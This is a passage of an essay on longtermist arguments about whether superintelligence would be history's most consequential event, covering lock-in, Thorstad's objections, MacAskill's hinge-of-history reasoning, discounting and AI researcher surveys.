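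He also suspects that changes to institutions or values are easier to undo than extinction, and so have higher rates of nullification. This fits the historical record. The engineering argument for lock-in amounts to the claim that AGI could lower the rate for institutions to roughly the rate for extinction. If that argument is wrong, a constitution belongs near the top of the table, however well designed it is.

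The model also gives a rough estimate of how much superintelligence would matter without lock-in. Suppose its outcome changed the chance of a flourishing civilisation by ten percentage points, people stayed near Earth, and a nullifying event occurred about once a century. Using Tarsney's figure for yearly welfare, the difference would be 60 billion years of healthy life, or ten years of civilisation's total welfare. That would be enormous, but not clearly bigger than the effect of the Industrial Revolution. If a nullifying event occurred only about once every million years, the same ten points would be worth 100,000 years of civilisation's total welfare.

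### Thorstad's case against long-lasting effects

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that people who think civilisation is in great danger have less reason to think that saving it would be astronomically valuable.

Suppose each century of civilisation is equally valuable and carries the same risk, r, of extinction. If people get through this century, civilisation can expect to last 1/r centuries, counting this one. Eliminating this century's risk raises the chance of getting through it by r, so the expected gain is r × 1/r, or exactly one century. The gain is the same whether the risk is 20% or 0.1%, because a higher risk gives people more to prevent now but also means something else will probably end civilisation soon afterwards.

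Thorstad then tries assumptions more favourable to longtermism. If the value of a century grows with the square of its distance from now, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 50,000 times as much as the present century when the risk is 0.2%, but only 4.5 times as much when the risk is 20%. In the model where every century has the same value and the risk is 20%, even cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century at once would be worth just five ninths of a century.

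Pessimists can avoid this result if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 1 in 10,000 in every later one. Surviving this century is then worth about 10,000 centuries, so cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, is worth about 200 centuries. If the risk stayed at 20% in every century, the same cut would be worth only a tenth of a century. Thorstad calls the claim that the danger is temporary the time of perils hypothesis, and he thinks the evidence for it is weak.

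People who expect lock-in rely on something like the time of perils hypothesis, since they expect the danger of upheaval to fall steeply after superintelligence. Loyal AI armies, close surveillance and the other mechanisms of lock-in could reduce the danger, but only if somebody used them successfully. A world with superintelligence and no lock-in might face a new danger every century, in which case little of the far future would depend on how the first superintelligence turned out.

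*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad's work, replies that the risk might be constant and still very low. The economist Nicholas Stern used a figure of 0.1% a year, which another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, thinks is at least ten times too high. If 0.1% and 0.01% are equally likely, civilisation's expected lifespan is the average of 1,000 and 10,000 years, or 5,500 years. Averaging the two risks first would give only about 1,800. The lower risk estimate therefore has much more influence on the expected lifespan, although 5,500 years is still far short of the millions that lock-in requires.

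Thorstad's more general objection, in *The scope of longtermism*, is that few actions have large, lasting effects, a pattern he calls rapid diminution. For example, suppose an action's long-run effects follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero with a standard deviation of ten lives. The chance of an effect larger than 50 lives is less than one in a million. The chance of an effect on billions of lives is so small that multiplying it by billions still gives almost nothing. A bell curve may be the wrong model, but rejecting it requires some reason to expect huge effects more often than it allows.

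Thorstad accepts that there are exceptions. Since the 1990s, American programmes known as the Space Guard Survey have spent about $70 million mapping roughly 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across. An asteroid this size hits Earth about once every 600,000 years. Thorstad assumes such an impact would have a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, and uses a low estimate of 10¹³ future lives. He concludes that the survey cost about $7 per life saved, compared with several thousand dollars for the best public health programmes.

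His inputs give about $42,000 per life, not $7, which seems to leave out the 1-in-6,000 chance of an impact. So on his low estimate of future lives, public health spending would have saved more lives per dollar than the survey. The survey would have saved far more on the higher estimates he cites, which go up to 10⁵⁵ lives.

Rapid diminution is one of three problems Thorstad raises. *Summary*, Harris's short guide to the paper, describes the other two. People might be unable to predict an action's lasting effects, or might fail to recognise the best long-term option even when they have it. Both are serious problems for someone deciding how to influence superintelligence, but neither makes superintelligence less consequential, since an event can determine the future without anyone foreseeing how. Only rapid diminution threatens the claim that superintelligence would be so consequential, because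 an event whose effects fade quickly doesn't determine the long-run future.

### Whether human futures differ much in value

Tarsney and Thorstad mostly discuss whether civilisation survives. In *Better Futures*, an essay series partly written with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) argues that how good the future is if civilisation survives may matter more.

MacAskill compares every future with the best feasible one, meaning the future that people would reach if things went better than in 99.99% of the possibilities. Suppose there is an 80% chance of avoiding extinction and permanent disempowerment this century, and the futures that avoid both are worth 10% of the best feasible one on average. Raising that chance to 100% would gain 20% × 10%, or 2% of the best feasible future's value. Keeping the chance at 80% but making all of those futures as good as the best feasible one would gain 80% ×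 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. MacAskill says these figures are close to his own views.

The variance measure can give an equally lopsided result. Suppose the average of 10% comes from a one-in-ten chance of the best feasible future and a nine-in-ten chance of one that is almost worthless by comparison. Learning whether civilisation will survive then removes only about 2% of the variance, because most of the uncertainty is about how good the future will be if it does. But if every surviving future is worth exactly 10%, learning whether civilisation will survive removes all of the variance. MacAskill's view that most of this century's fall in variance will come from things other than extinction and AI takeover therefore requires surviving futures to differ greatly in value.

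The essay *No Easy Eutopia* argues that futures differ greatly in value and that the best ones are hard to reach. MacAskill and Moorhouse define a eutopia as a future at least 90% as good as the best feasible one. They compare reaching it to sailing to an uninhabited island, which is easy only if the island is large and close or the crew navigate well. They think the island is small, meaning that few futures qualify, partly because a future's value may be the product of several factors. If there are five factors and a civilisation scores 70% on each, it gets only 17% of the possible value. A future could be free of poverty, disease and war and still fall far short because its people were wrong about something like the moral status of digital minds.

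Even if only a narrow range of futures would be very good, it would be easy to reach one if everyone aimed for it. *Convergence and Compromise*, the next essay in the series, considers whether people would come to agree about what is good and want to bring it about. If they did, it might hardly matter who built superintelligence first. MacAskill and Moorhouse think such agreement is unlikely.

A chance of convergence would also greatly reduce how much depends on the outcome. In the contest that settled 64% of the variance, the chance of a good future was 90% or 10% depending on the winner. Suppose there is a 50% chance that both groups would eventually adopt the same values, and that those values would give even odds of a good future. The probabilities become 70% and 30%, and the contest settles only 16% of the variance. Someone who thinks convergence is as likely as not should therefore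 expect the outcome to settle much less than half of what it would without convergence.

Trade could have a similar effect even if people didn't agree about values. Suppose most people care only about life on Earth, while a tenth want distant galaxies full of flourishing minds. The majority could give up the galaxies in exchange for a small concession at home, and both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. The minority's values would then shape most of the universe even though the minority had little power. However, trade wouldn't help if both groups wanted the same galaxies for incompatible purposes. It could also go wrong if some people tried to get a better deal by threatening to create things that others found horrifying.

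A dictator could block both ways of reaching the island by refusing to trade with people who had other moral views and never listening to their arguments. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill adds that people who seize total power are more likely than average to be sadists, narcissists or psychopaths. He thinks such a ruler would be more likely than a random person to do something like torture enemies for entertainment. A world dictatorship and a world of many powers may therefore differ more in value than two democracies would, even if all of them lasted equally long.

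These arguments don't require belief in objective moral facts. MacAskill says that people who reject such facts can replace "the correct moral view" with the preferences they would have after ideal reflection. That would make convergence harder, because people's preferences might still differ after ideal reflection.

### If another civilisation took our place

If humans went extinct, another species or aliens might take our place, though the stakes argument usually treats extinction as the loss of everything. If we round both of MacAskill's guesses about this to 50%, the probability that neither would replace us is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%.

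If replacement civilisations would on average be as good as ours, preventing this kind of extinction is worth about 75% less than it would be without them, the figure MacAskill gives as an example. If they would be half as good, preventing it is worth about 38% less. If they would be more than a third better than ours, extinction would improve the long-run future on average.

A replacement might take a very long time to arrive, but by Bostrom's arithmetic the delay would matter surprisingly little. A delay of 100 million years would lose less expected value than a ten-percentage-point increase in existential risk.

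The odds are highly uncertain. Tarsney thinks it safe to assume that replacements appear no more than once every million years on average, but he allows that they could be far rarer. He cites research in which plausible estimates of how often intelligent civilisations arise differ by more than 200 orders of magnitude.

The possibility that another civilisation would replace ours makes AI takeover look worse compared with extinction, because AI systems that killed everyone and then spread through space might leave no room for another species to evolve or for aliens to settle. If the AI civilisation were worthless, the universe could lose nearly all the value this region might have had, while extinction with equally good replacements would lose a quarter of it. But if the AI civilisation were as good as ours, the takeover would cause almost no loss of value in the long run, however terrible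 it was for the people who died.

The possibility of replacement also weakens the case for some other candidates for the most consequential event. A pandemic that killed every human but spared other mammals would determine less of the future than it seems to, because another species might get a chance to shape it. A world government enforced by AI would leave no such chance if it lasted and expanded.

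### Discounting, possible people and tiny probabilities

The calculations so far depend on the assumptions that a year of happy life is equally good whenever it happens and whoever lives it, and that a tiny chance of a vast benefit is worth its full expected value. Many people reject at least one of them.

Some people think future benefits matter less just because they come later. If they discount by 1% a year, a permanent effect is worth only 100 times its yearly value, and less than 1% of that total comes from more than 500 years away. In Tarsney's model, a 1% discount has the same effect as a nullifying event every century, and it makes the pandemic research worth about a millionth as much as the public health programmes, even if people settle the stars. At that rate, superintelligence might still be the most consequential event in history, but only if it changed people's lives more than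 its rivals did over a few centuries. A discount of one part in a million a year would leave a claim about hundreds of thousands of years mostly intact.

Another objection is that nobody is worse off for never having existed. Person-affecting views, as philosophers call them, hold that what matters is how well things go for people who exist now or will exist anyway. Bostrom accepted in 2003 that, on such a view, extinction would be bad mainly because the six billion people then alive would lose an average of about 40 years of life each. He put this loss in the same range as the harm from poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing extinction would be very important but wouldn't take priority over everything else.

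He added that advanced technology might let people alive today live for billions of years with greatly expanded minds, which would bring the astronomical numbers back. He thought it overconfident to give this less than a 1% chance, and even a 1% chance could be worth an enormous amount to each person. This assumes that each year doesn't become less valuable in a very long life, which people might reasonably doubt. Someone who wants to maximise total welfare should nearly always prefer developing superintelligence safely to developing it quickly, but someone who cares only about present people has to weigh the risk of catastrophe against the certainty that many of them will die while they wait.

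Person-affecting views also make it hard to explain why locking in a bad society would be wrong. A permanent tyranny and a permanent democracy would contain entirely different people, since any large change in society affects who meets whom and when they have children. On a strict version of the view, the tyranny makes none of its future citizens worse off, because they would not otherwise have existed. But many people who see no reason to create happy lives still think it wrong to create miserable ones. They would care a great deal about preventing a lasting, miserable tyranny, even if they cared little whether the galaxies stayed empty.

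The last assumption concerns "fanaticism", the philosophers' term for a willingness to let tiny probabilities of vast value decide what to do. Tarsney suggests measuring it by how much probability one has to ignore, starting with the best and worst possibilities, before the decision changes. On pessimistic assumptions, the case for the pandemic research could depend on possibilities with a combined probability of around 1 in 10¹⁸ or less. On optimistic assumptions, it could hold until the ignored possibilities had a combined probability of 1 in 100 million or more.

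A donor who refuses to gamble on such odds can still believe that superintelligence would be the most consequential event in history. The probability in Tarsney's example is tiny mostly because a million dollars is a very small fraction of what humanity could spend. The outcome of superintelligence might change the chance of a good future by tens of percentage points even if no single donor could do much about it. But if the donor thinks lock-in has only a one-in-a-billion chance, they would have to reject the argument from permanence for the same reason they refuse to gamble.

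People who aren't sure which moral theory is right face a similar choice. If they multiply the stakes under each theory by their confidence in it, even a little confidence in total utilitarianism (the view that we should maximise the sum of everyone's welfare) could outweigh everything else, because that theory values the far future so highly. Tarsney notes that philosophers disagree about whether to treat moral uncertainty this way. Someone who refuses to stake everything on a remote chance of settling the galaxies has much the same reason not to stake everything on a theory they have little confidence in.

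## The argument from base rates that our time is unlikely to be the decisive one

If the future is as large as Bostrom thinks, almost everyone who ever lives will live long after us. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the people alive now were the ones who settled how that future goes. MacAskill developed this argument in his chapter on Parfit's "hinge of history" and concluded that we are probably not living at the most influential time. Many longtermists he knew disagreed. In an earlier version, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (MacAskill, 2019), he wrote that they would give this century more than a 30% chance of being the most influential ever.

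### One in a million trillion

MacAskill tests the claim that we are among the most influential of the astronomical number of people who will ever live. He suggests taking "among the most influential" to mean the top million.

He begins with the self-sampling assumption, which he takes from Bostrom. Before looking at any evidence about our position, we should reason as if we had been picked at random from everyone who ever lives. For example, Scotland has 5.4 million people, so the starting probability (the "prior") that a particular Scot is one of the country's 100 funniest people is 100 in 5.4 million, or 1 in 54,000.

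Earth will stay habitable for about a billion years. At a billion people per century, that makes 10¹⁶ people. If people also settled 0.1% of the Milky Way's hundred billion stars, with as many people around each, the total would be 10²⁴. The prior probability of being among the million most influential people is then 10⁶/10²⁴, or one in a million trillion. A poker player has about the same chance of being dealt three royal flushes in a row. Even if only a hundred trillion people are still to come, the prior is one in a hundred million.

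Evidence can overcome a low prior. The updated odds are the prior odds multiplied by the Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Raising a probability from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 takes a Bayes factor of about 10 million. A randomised trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance has a Bayes factor of around 3, and statisticians call a Bayes factor of 100 "decisive".

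MacAskill doubts that the case for lock-in comes near 10 million. It consists of informal arguments about future events, unsupported by data or well-understood mechanisms, and few outside critics had examined it closely when he wrote. He sees no reason to give it much more weight than the evidence from one decent trial.

But enormous Bayes factors are common in ordinary life. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a prior probability of about 1 in 10⁶⁸, yet looking at the cards is enough to establish that they are in that order. MacAskill answers that some unlikely claims are also "fishy", meaning that there is a reasonably plausible alternative explanation for why they seem true. If the cards come out in perfect order, from the two of clubs upwards, it is far more likely that nobody shuffled them than that a fair shuffle produced that order.

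Bad reasoning could also explain why a person finds the case for their own time being decisive convincing. Suppose there is a 1% chance that people at an ordinary time would mistakenly become convinced that their time was decisive. With a prior of 1 in 100 million, a person who finds the case convincing should think it about a million times more likely that they are mistaken than that they are right. Better arguments help only if they make such a mistake much less likely.

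### Why people might overrate their own time

People notice what is happening around them more easily than they imagine technologies and institutions that don't exist yet. MacAskill's example of this salience bias is Li Si, a philosopher of the Qin state in ancient China, who urged his ruler to conquer the rival lords at once because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". Qin did conquer them, and emperors ruled China for most of the next 2,100 years, so Li Si was right that the moment mattered. But the Qin dynasty itself collapsed after about 15 years.

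Confirmation bias could also make the present seem more dangerous than it is. MacAskill wanted the world to do more about extinction risk, and he admits that people like him have a motive to exaggerate the danger. In the 2019 version, he adds that people have often overestimated the dangers of new technology, including trains and bicycles. He calls these examples anecdotes and would like someone to study how often people overreact and underreact.

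In that version, MacAskill also estimates how strong the evidence for a hinge can be. Followers of Jesus or Muhammad, people living through the Reformation and people who fought in the world wars could all have made a good case that they were living at the decisive time. He supposes that people can make such a case in at least one ordinary century in a hundred. The Bayes factor is then at most 100, so the evidence can raise a prior of 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000 at most. His final estimate for this century was between 0.1% and 1%, although he called it "very made-up and very unstable".

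The one-in-a-hundred figure assumes that all these cases are equally strong. A Protestant in 1530 had good reason to think the Reformation would shape Europe for centuries, but had no way to ensure that its doctrines would survive every later generation's doubts. The argument that AGI could preserve a constitution relies on error correction and copying, which Protestants didn't have. If only one ordinary century in 10,000 produces a case of that kind, the same calculation allows a Bayes factor of up to 10,000. Still, people tend to find their own century's arguments unusually good because those are the ones they know best.

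Toby Ord objected to this prior and proposed a Jeffreys prior instead, a standard formula for estimating an unknown rate from very little data. It puts the chance that a century brings a final, decisive event at 50% before any centuries have passed, and at 1 in 2(n+1) for the next century after n centuries without the event. Our species has existed for about 3,000 centuries, which makes the chance about 1 in 6,000. If we count only from the first governments, about 50 centuries ago, it is about 1 in 100.

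The gap between those two answers illustrates MacAskill's objection that the result depends heavily on which people or times one counts. He also objects that Ord's approach would have predicted that the most influential people lived in the past, and that it gives "most influential" a different prior from "funniest" or "most beautiful". But influence differs from funniness because lock-in or extinction would stop later people from having the same influence, whereas a very funny person doesn't stop anyone later from being funnier. If each century had a 1% chance of settling the future for good, the first century would be about 20,000 times as likely as the thousandth to be the one that settled it. MacAskill accepts that earlier people may well have more influence, but thinks this has to come from specific arguments rather than the prior.

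### Mogensen's correction

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, argues that the calculation tests the wrong claim. MacAskill's version of the hypothesis includes the assumption that humanity goes on to fill a large part of the galaxy. If we knew this version was true, we would know that humans weren't about to die out, so preventing extinction would not be urgent. Parfit meant nearly the opposite, that human survival is especially uncertain now.

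The natural repair is to say only that the expected number of future people is astronomical, which leaves room for early extinction. That changes the mathematics. Let N be the number of people alive now or in the future, counted in millions. If we knew that N was n, the self-sampling assumption would make the chance of being in the top million 1/n. As we don't know N, we have to average over its possible values:

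Pr(top million) = Σ (1/n) × Pr(N = n) = E(1/N)

The probability should be calculated as E(1/N), the average of 1/N across the possible numbers of people, rather than 1/E(N), which is 1 divided by the average number of people. Suppose a queue is equally likely to contain only you or a million people including you, in random order. Your chance of being at the front is just over 50%, because half the time there is nobody else in the queue. Dividing 1 by the average length, about 500,000, would wrongly give 1 in 500,000.

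Mogensen supposes there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last. N is then 7,700, so this possibility contributes 0.1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000, and other possibilities can only add to that. The result is about thirteen orders of magnitude above one in a million trillion.

This correction mainly helps versions of the hinge claim in which everyone dies soon, because nearly all of the 1 in 77,000 comes from those futures. The chance of being in the top million and having a trillion trillion successors is still about one in a million trillion. So a person who used this prior and then found strong evidence of being at the hinge should conclude that humanity is almost certainly about to end, if that evidence is equally compatible with a short future and a long one. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with Parfit's hope that wise action could carry us through.

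It also does little to support the claim that superintelligence will determine the course of a very long future. If a permanent constitution governs trillions of people, N is huge and the original calculation still applies. If AI systems kill everyone and replace us, the answer depends on whether those systems count among the "people" we imagine ourselves randomly drawn from, which the self-sampling assumption doesn't specify.

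Mogensen considers whether counting past people could rescue MacAskill's argument. At least 100 billion people have already lived, so the prior probability of being among the million most influential people of all time is at most 1 in 100,000. Mogensen replies that someone deciding whether to act now or save for later only needs to compare the present with the future. MacAskill also believes that we have more influence than anyone in the past, so he can hardly use the number of past people as evidence that we don't.

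### Whether later people will have more influence

MacAskill's other argument doesn't depend on a prior. He thinks that influence has grown through history, mainly because knowledge has, and that knowledge will keep growing. We should therefore expect future people to have more influence than we do.

He compares us with a well-educated European in 1600, who believed that witches could summon storms, that mice came from piles of straw and that women mattered less than men. Such a person didn't know about the risk from asteroids and couldn't have reduced it. Even a philanthropist in 1970 had never heard of nuclear winter, which scientists first described in the 1980s, and moral philosophers had barely begun to study how to value future populations. We would want both of them to have saved their money for us. People in 2300 may feel the same about us, since nobody today has a good theory of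 how to handle tiny probabilities of vast value, or knows how large a catastrophe civilisation could survive.

Suppose a donor has a 60% chance of choosing the right project, and someone a century from now would have an 80% chance. Passing the money on raises its expected value by a third, even if it earns no interest. Waiting eventually stops making sense, because knowledge will grow more slowly and each generation that waits has less of the future left to improve.

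The comparison with 1600 assumes that values have improved as well as changed. *Some initial thoughts on "Are We Living At The Hinge Of History"?*, a set of notes on the chapter, suggests that changes in values may be only changes in fashion. Recent societies would then seem wiser to us only because they think more like us. A donor who believed this would have less reason to trust later generations with the money.

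Mogensen finds it strange that influence should grow over time, so that later people have more of it than the people who shaped them. People in 1600 helped determine what people in 1700 wanted and could do, and so on down to us. MacAskill can say that influence grows only because his definition counts the good people do by spending directly and leaves out what they do by investing. He counts recruiting more altruists as investment, but he seems to count shaping the values of the age, for instance through a church, as direct spending. He mentions it as a possible exception to his claim that people in 1600 had few good opportunities. Mogensen sees no principled reason for treating the two differently.

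If investing were defined as using resources now for the sake of the distant future, everything a longtermist does would count as investment, and the question of whether to spend or invest would have only one answer.

It is also unclear whose probabilities we should use to judge how much good people in the past could do. MacAskill says we should use our own. By that standard, ignorance would have limited what a farmer in 1600 thought of trying, but not how much good the farmer could have done. Mogensen suggests fixing this by imagining that people in the past had tried to do the most good, using their beliefs to work out what they would have chosen and ours to judge the results.

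Even if that problem is fixed, the trend may not be a reason to wait. Suppose a pound spent directly did 1 unit of good in 1600, 10 in 1970 and 100 today, and a pound invested did the same amount of good at each date. Direct spending has become a hundred times as effective, but it has always done as much good as investing. Mogensen points out that a donor needs to know the difference between the good done by each, and MacAskill compares only how much good direct spending does at different times.

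Lock-in is a stronger objection to the argument, because knowledge is useless to people who can no longer change anything. MacAskill treats the risk of lock-in or extinction as a separate reason not to wait, outside his measure of influence, and that risk could outweigh the benefits of waiting. If there is a 1% chance each year that someone settles the future for good, the chance that it is still open in 200 years is only about 13%. Money invested at 5% a year would grow about 17,000-fold in that time, which would more than make up for the risk. But a yearly chance of lock-in just under 5% would cancel that return completely, and this is roughly the yearly risk implied by an even chance of lock-in within 14 years.

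A donor also can't send money to people a million years from now. MacAskill accepts that it may be enough to compare the present with the next 1,000 years. He still thinks it unlikely that today's people would rank first, but the odds against it are no longer astronomical. *Some initial thoughts* gives an example in which the next 1,000 years contain one 20-year period when altruists should spend rather than save, so the prior that we are in it is 20/1,000, or 1 in 50.

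| Claim | Prior | After a Bayes factor of 3 | After a Bayes factor of 100 | Factor needed to reach 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We are in the top million of a hundred trillion people | 1 in 100 million | 3 in 100 million | 1 in a million | 11 million |
| We are in the top million, with a 10% chance that this generation is the last | 1 in 77,000 | 1 in 26,000 | 1 in 770 | 8,600 |
| We are in the best 20 years of the next 1,000 | 1 in 50 | 6% | 67% | 5.4 |

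Evidence that barely changes the probability in the first row is enough to make the claim in the last row more likely than not. So people who disagree about whether this is "the hinge of history" may agree about the evidence but be answering different questions.

### Being early, on one planet and growing fast

Under the self-sampling assumption, we ignore what we know about our position in history only when we set our prior. That position is plainly unusual, and MacAskill thinks this should greatly raise our estimate of the probability that our time is the decisive one.

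All of humanity lives on one planet, so a single disaster could reach everyone, and one person's resources are an unusually large share of the total. A message can also go round the world in an instant, whereas it would take years to travel between neighbouring stars. MacAskill thinks some of this matters less than it appears. The chance of an asteroid collision is only about one in a hundred million a year, and a hostile superintelligence that could kill everyone on one planet could probably do the same on two. He also thinks humans may stay on Earth for tens of thousands of years, so a great many people may share any advantage that comes from living on one planet.

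MacAskill considers economic growth the strongest argument that our time is unusually influential. If the world economy grew by only 2% a year for the next 10,000 years, it would produce 10¹⁹ times today's output for every atom in the galaxy, so growth must slow down long before then. When growth is fast, people also work through possible inventions quickly, which makes them more likely to reach a critical one. MacAskill says that anyone who sees at least a 10% chance that the most influential time is one of unusually fast growth should see at least a 10% chance that it falls in the same 10,000-year period as ours.

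Spread evenly over 100 centuries, that 10% comes to 0.1% for each. A century picked at random from the billion years for which Earth stays habitable would get 1 in 10 million. So this one piece of evidence raises the probability about 10,000-fold, a hundred times the threshold statisticians call decisive. MacAskill's doubt that any argument could shift the prior so far is hard to maintain, even on his own figures. However, the argument doesn't favour this century over the next few dozen, and fast growth may give longtermists less influence, because long-term plans are more likely to work when the world is stable.

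Several people who replied to MacAskill on the Effective Altruism Forum, where he posted the 2019 version, thought he had misidentified the source of the improbability. If a trillion trillion people will ever live, the chance that a random person is among the first 100 billion or so is about 1 in 10 trillion. Yet if the future is that long, we are among them. Within that group, the chance of being one of the million most influential people is 1 in 100,000. So thirteen of the eighteen orders of magnitude in his prior come from being early, and only five from being influential.

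This works only if the most influential people are likely to live early, but there are decent reasons to think they do. A small population on one planet is easier to wipe out than a civilisation spread over many stars, whose parts may eventually be too far apart to affect one another. Lock-in, too, can happen only before the future is settled. Even so, five orders of magnitude is a large gap, and closing it requires evidence that our time is special among early times.

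Someone who still finds it implausible that we live so early in history could conclude that the future will be short, or that we live in a simulation and so aren't early. In the 2019 version of his argument, MacAskill pointed out that our descendants would probably be most interested in simulating the decisive period, just as historians study the Industrial Revolution more than fourth-century Indonesia. He was reluctant to conclude that we live in a simulation, and preferred the more mundane explanation that some arguments for our time being decisive are weak.

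Karnofsky, in *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, replies that every view of humanity's future is remarkable. He thinks civilisation may develop the means to spread through the galaxy this century, though he was sceptical for years because it seemed so unlikely that he lived at such a special time. A more cautious person, who might expect this to take 500 or even 100,000 years, still has to believe that we live just before a nearly empty galaxy fills up. The universe is nearly 14 billion years old, and a difference of 100,000 years would be too small to see on a chart of that history.

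The only way to avoid the conclusion that our time is special is to be confident that civilisation will never spread through the galaxy. Karnofsky lists reasons why it might not, including extinction, aliens and some unknown limit on technology, and gives them a combined probability of more than 50%. But he would find it odd to call them overwhelmingly likely, since that would take great confidence about what no future society will ever do. His argument defeats the objection that a view must be wrong if it makes our time special. However, it doesn't establish whether the special period lasts a decade or a thousand centuries, and someone would need to know that to call this century the decisive one.

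### The most influential people and the decisive event

People in this debate often confuse the claim that people alive today are the most influential who will ever live with the claim that superintelligence will be the most consequential event in history. If someone built superintelligence 300 years from now and it determined the rest of the future, the second claim would be true, but the first would probably be false.

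MacAskill argues that people who can't believe they are among the most influential ever must reject the story Bostrom and Yudkowsky tell about superintelligence. He adds that its defenders can't call the present merely "enormously influential", because on their story it settles everything. But the story includes claims about both timing and consequences, and disbelief about our own position could count against either. A person could accept the consequences but expect them at a different time. *Some initial thoughts* suggests changing the claim about consequences instead, so that lock-in happens but ends after a time that is moderate by cosmic standards.

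The self-sampling prior concerns where a person is likely to fall in history, so it can't show whether any event is decisive. Suppose that every generation in a long history used it to conclude that its own time was not the decisive one. Nearly all of them would be right, but if there was a decisive time, the generation living through it would be wrong.

The low prior on ours being the decisive time becomes more relevant to the consequences of superintelligence as its arrival date becomes more certain. If superintelligence might be a million years away, someone who doubts that we are special can expect it later. If there is strong evidence that it will arrive within 20 years, they have to doubt instead that it will settle anything or that the future will be so long. Rapid progress in AI therefore makes it more plausible that superintelligence will arrive soon, but also gives the base-rate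 argument more force against the claim that it will be decisive. How much force depends mainly on whether the thirteen orders of magnitude for being early count against superintelligence in particular. They don't, because we would be just as early if nobody ever built it.

The argument from growing knowledge applies only to the first claim. People in 2300 might understand far better than we do how to improve the world but have no chance to influence another event as consequential as superintelligence.

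Salience bias may lead us to overrate AI, which is in the news every day, while the events that might matter more in 5,000 years don't have names yet. In his 2019 version of the argument, MacAskill lists some that we can imagine, such as a last world war that leaves one global culture, the worldwide victory of a single religion, a world government, and the first settlement of other solar systems. He thinks the most influential future times will probably be influential for reasons nobody has thought of. A defender of superintelligence can answer that it would affect who won such a war or wrote the world government's constitution, and that lock-in would prevent later rivals from having a comparable effect. That answer assumes the lock-in would last, so it can't be used as evidence that it would.

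### Why MacAskill changed his emphasis

When 80,000 Hours asked MacAskill in 2025 about his earlier scepticism, he said he now took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years, followed by an intelligence explosion. His estimate that about a third of the variance in the future's value will disappear this century doesn't strictly contradict his chapter, which is about how much good people can do now, but it implies that this century is far from typical. Wiblin (2026) reports that MacAskill and his colleagues spent the following year working on how to get the world safely through the transition to superintelligence.

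MacAskill explained the change by contrasting two ways of predicting. Taking the "outside view" means expecting the future to resemble the past, and his base-rate argument relies on it. Taking the "inside view" means trying to understand the mechanism behind a trend and following the trend even when the result looks strange. He told 80,000 Hours that he had been informally comparing their records for several years and that the inside view kept doing better. In early 2020, people who took the exponential spread of the coronavirus seriously saw what was coming. People who reasoned in the same way also did well at predicting the arrival of vaccines, the growth of solar power and progress in AI, and some of them made a lot of money from it.

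This track record addresses the part of his original argument that said our reasoning about such things was unreliable, but it is fairly weak evidence. He said he wished he had kept score more formally, and successes are easier to remember than failures. The predictions also came true or failed within a few years. Someone who correctly forecast the price of solar panels in 2025 has shown skill with trends, but hasn't been tested on whether a constitution could last a million years.

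He also said that the evidence about AI had become much better. Companies now had models that did fairly well on tests of machine-learning research, and researchers had documented how fast computing power and algorithms were improving. This evidence bears mostly on when superintelligence will arrive, and less on whether anyone could use it to settle the future, the part that the self-sampling prior makes hardest to believe.

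MacAskill's most interesting reason answers an objection he had raised in the chapter, that fast economic growth might make the next few thousand years special but didn't single out the present. He told 80,000 Hours that investment in AI does single out the present, because AI is going from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, and that can happen only once. If AI spending began at 1% of world output and doubled every year while output stayed the same, it would exceed the whole economy in under seven years. Progress that depends on rising investment should therefore be unusually fast for five or ten years and then slow down, unless AI has by then begun to drive its own improvement.

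MacAskill didn't say the self-sampling assumption was wrong, or work out how far the new evidence should move someone who accepts it. He acknowledged that superforecasters, people with exceptionally good records of predicting events, tend to take the outside view and don't share many of his new opinions.

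## What experts, forecasters and critics say of the claim

Pollsters have rarely asked whether superintelligence would determine the long-run future. They usually ask when AI will match human abilities, how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, or how much it will change the economy. The answers bear on parts of the claim, but people in the field often address it more fully in their own essays.

### What AI researchers expect

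AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, runs the best-known series of surveys. It collected answers for the fourth in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio, a Hungarian business site, reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of the replies.

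AI Impacts asked researchers how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania adds that a quarter of them said 1% or less and a quarter said 25% or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

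This question bears directly on the claim because it asks about permanence, but it covers only one kind of permanent outcome. A human dictatorship that lasted a million years wouldn't count. Suppose that disempowerment has probability p and would make the future worthless, and that otherwise the future is equally likely to be good or worthless, whatever superintelligence does. Whether AI disempowers humanity then accounts for p/(1+p) of the variance in the future's value. That share is about 1%, 9% and 20% for the lower-quartile, median and upper-quartile estimates of p among the researchers. To call superintelligence the most consequential event there will ever be, most of them would also have to believe that it determines much of the future's value even if humans stay in charge.

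AI Impacts has also asked researchers about the overall long-run effect on humanity of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents divide 100% probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". In the 2023 round, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Many researchers therefore accept that the possible outcomes differ greatly in value. However, AI Impacts' example of an extremely good outcome is rapid growth in human flourishing, which might not last.

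A smaller survey of 103 AI researchers, conducted by the news outlet Cybernews in October 2026, shows the same spread of opinion. According to the Romanian site Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long term and 29.1% expected it to be bad. About 6% thought superintelligence already existed, which suggests that respondents understood the term quite differently. *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, in the French magazine Alliancy, reports that 69.6% said superintelligence would need a fundamental breakthrough.

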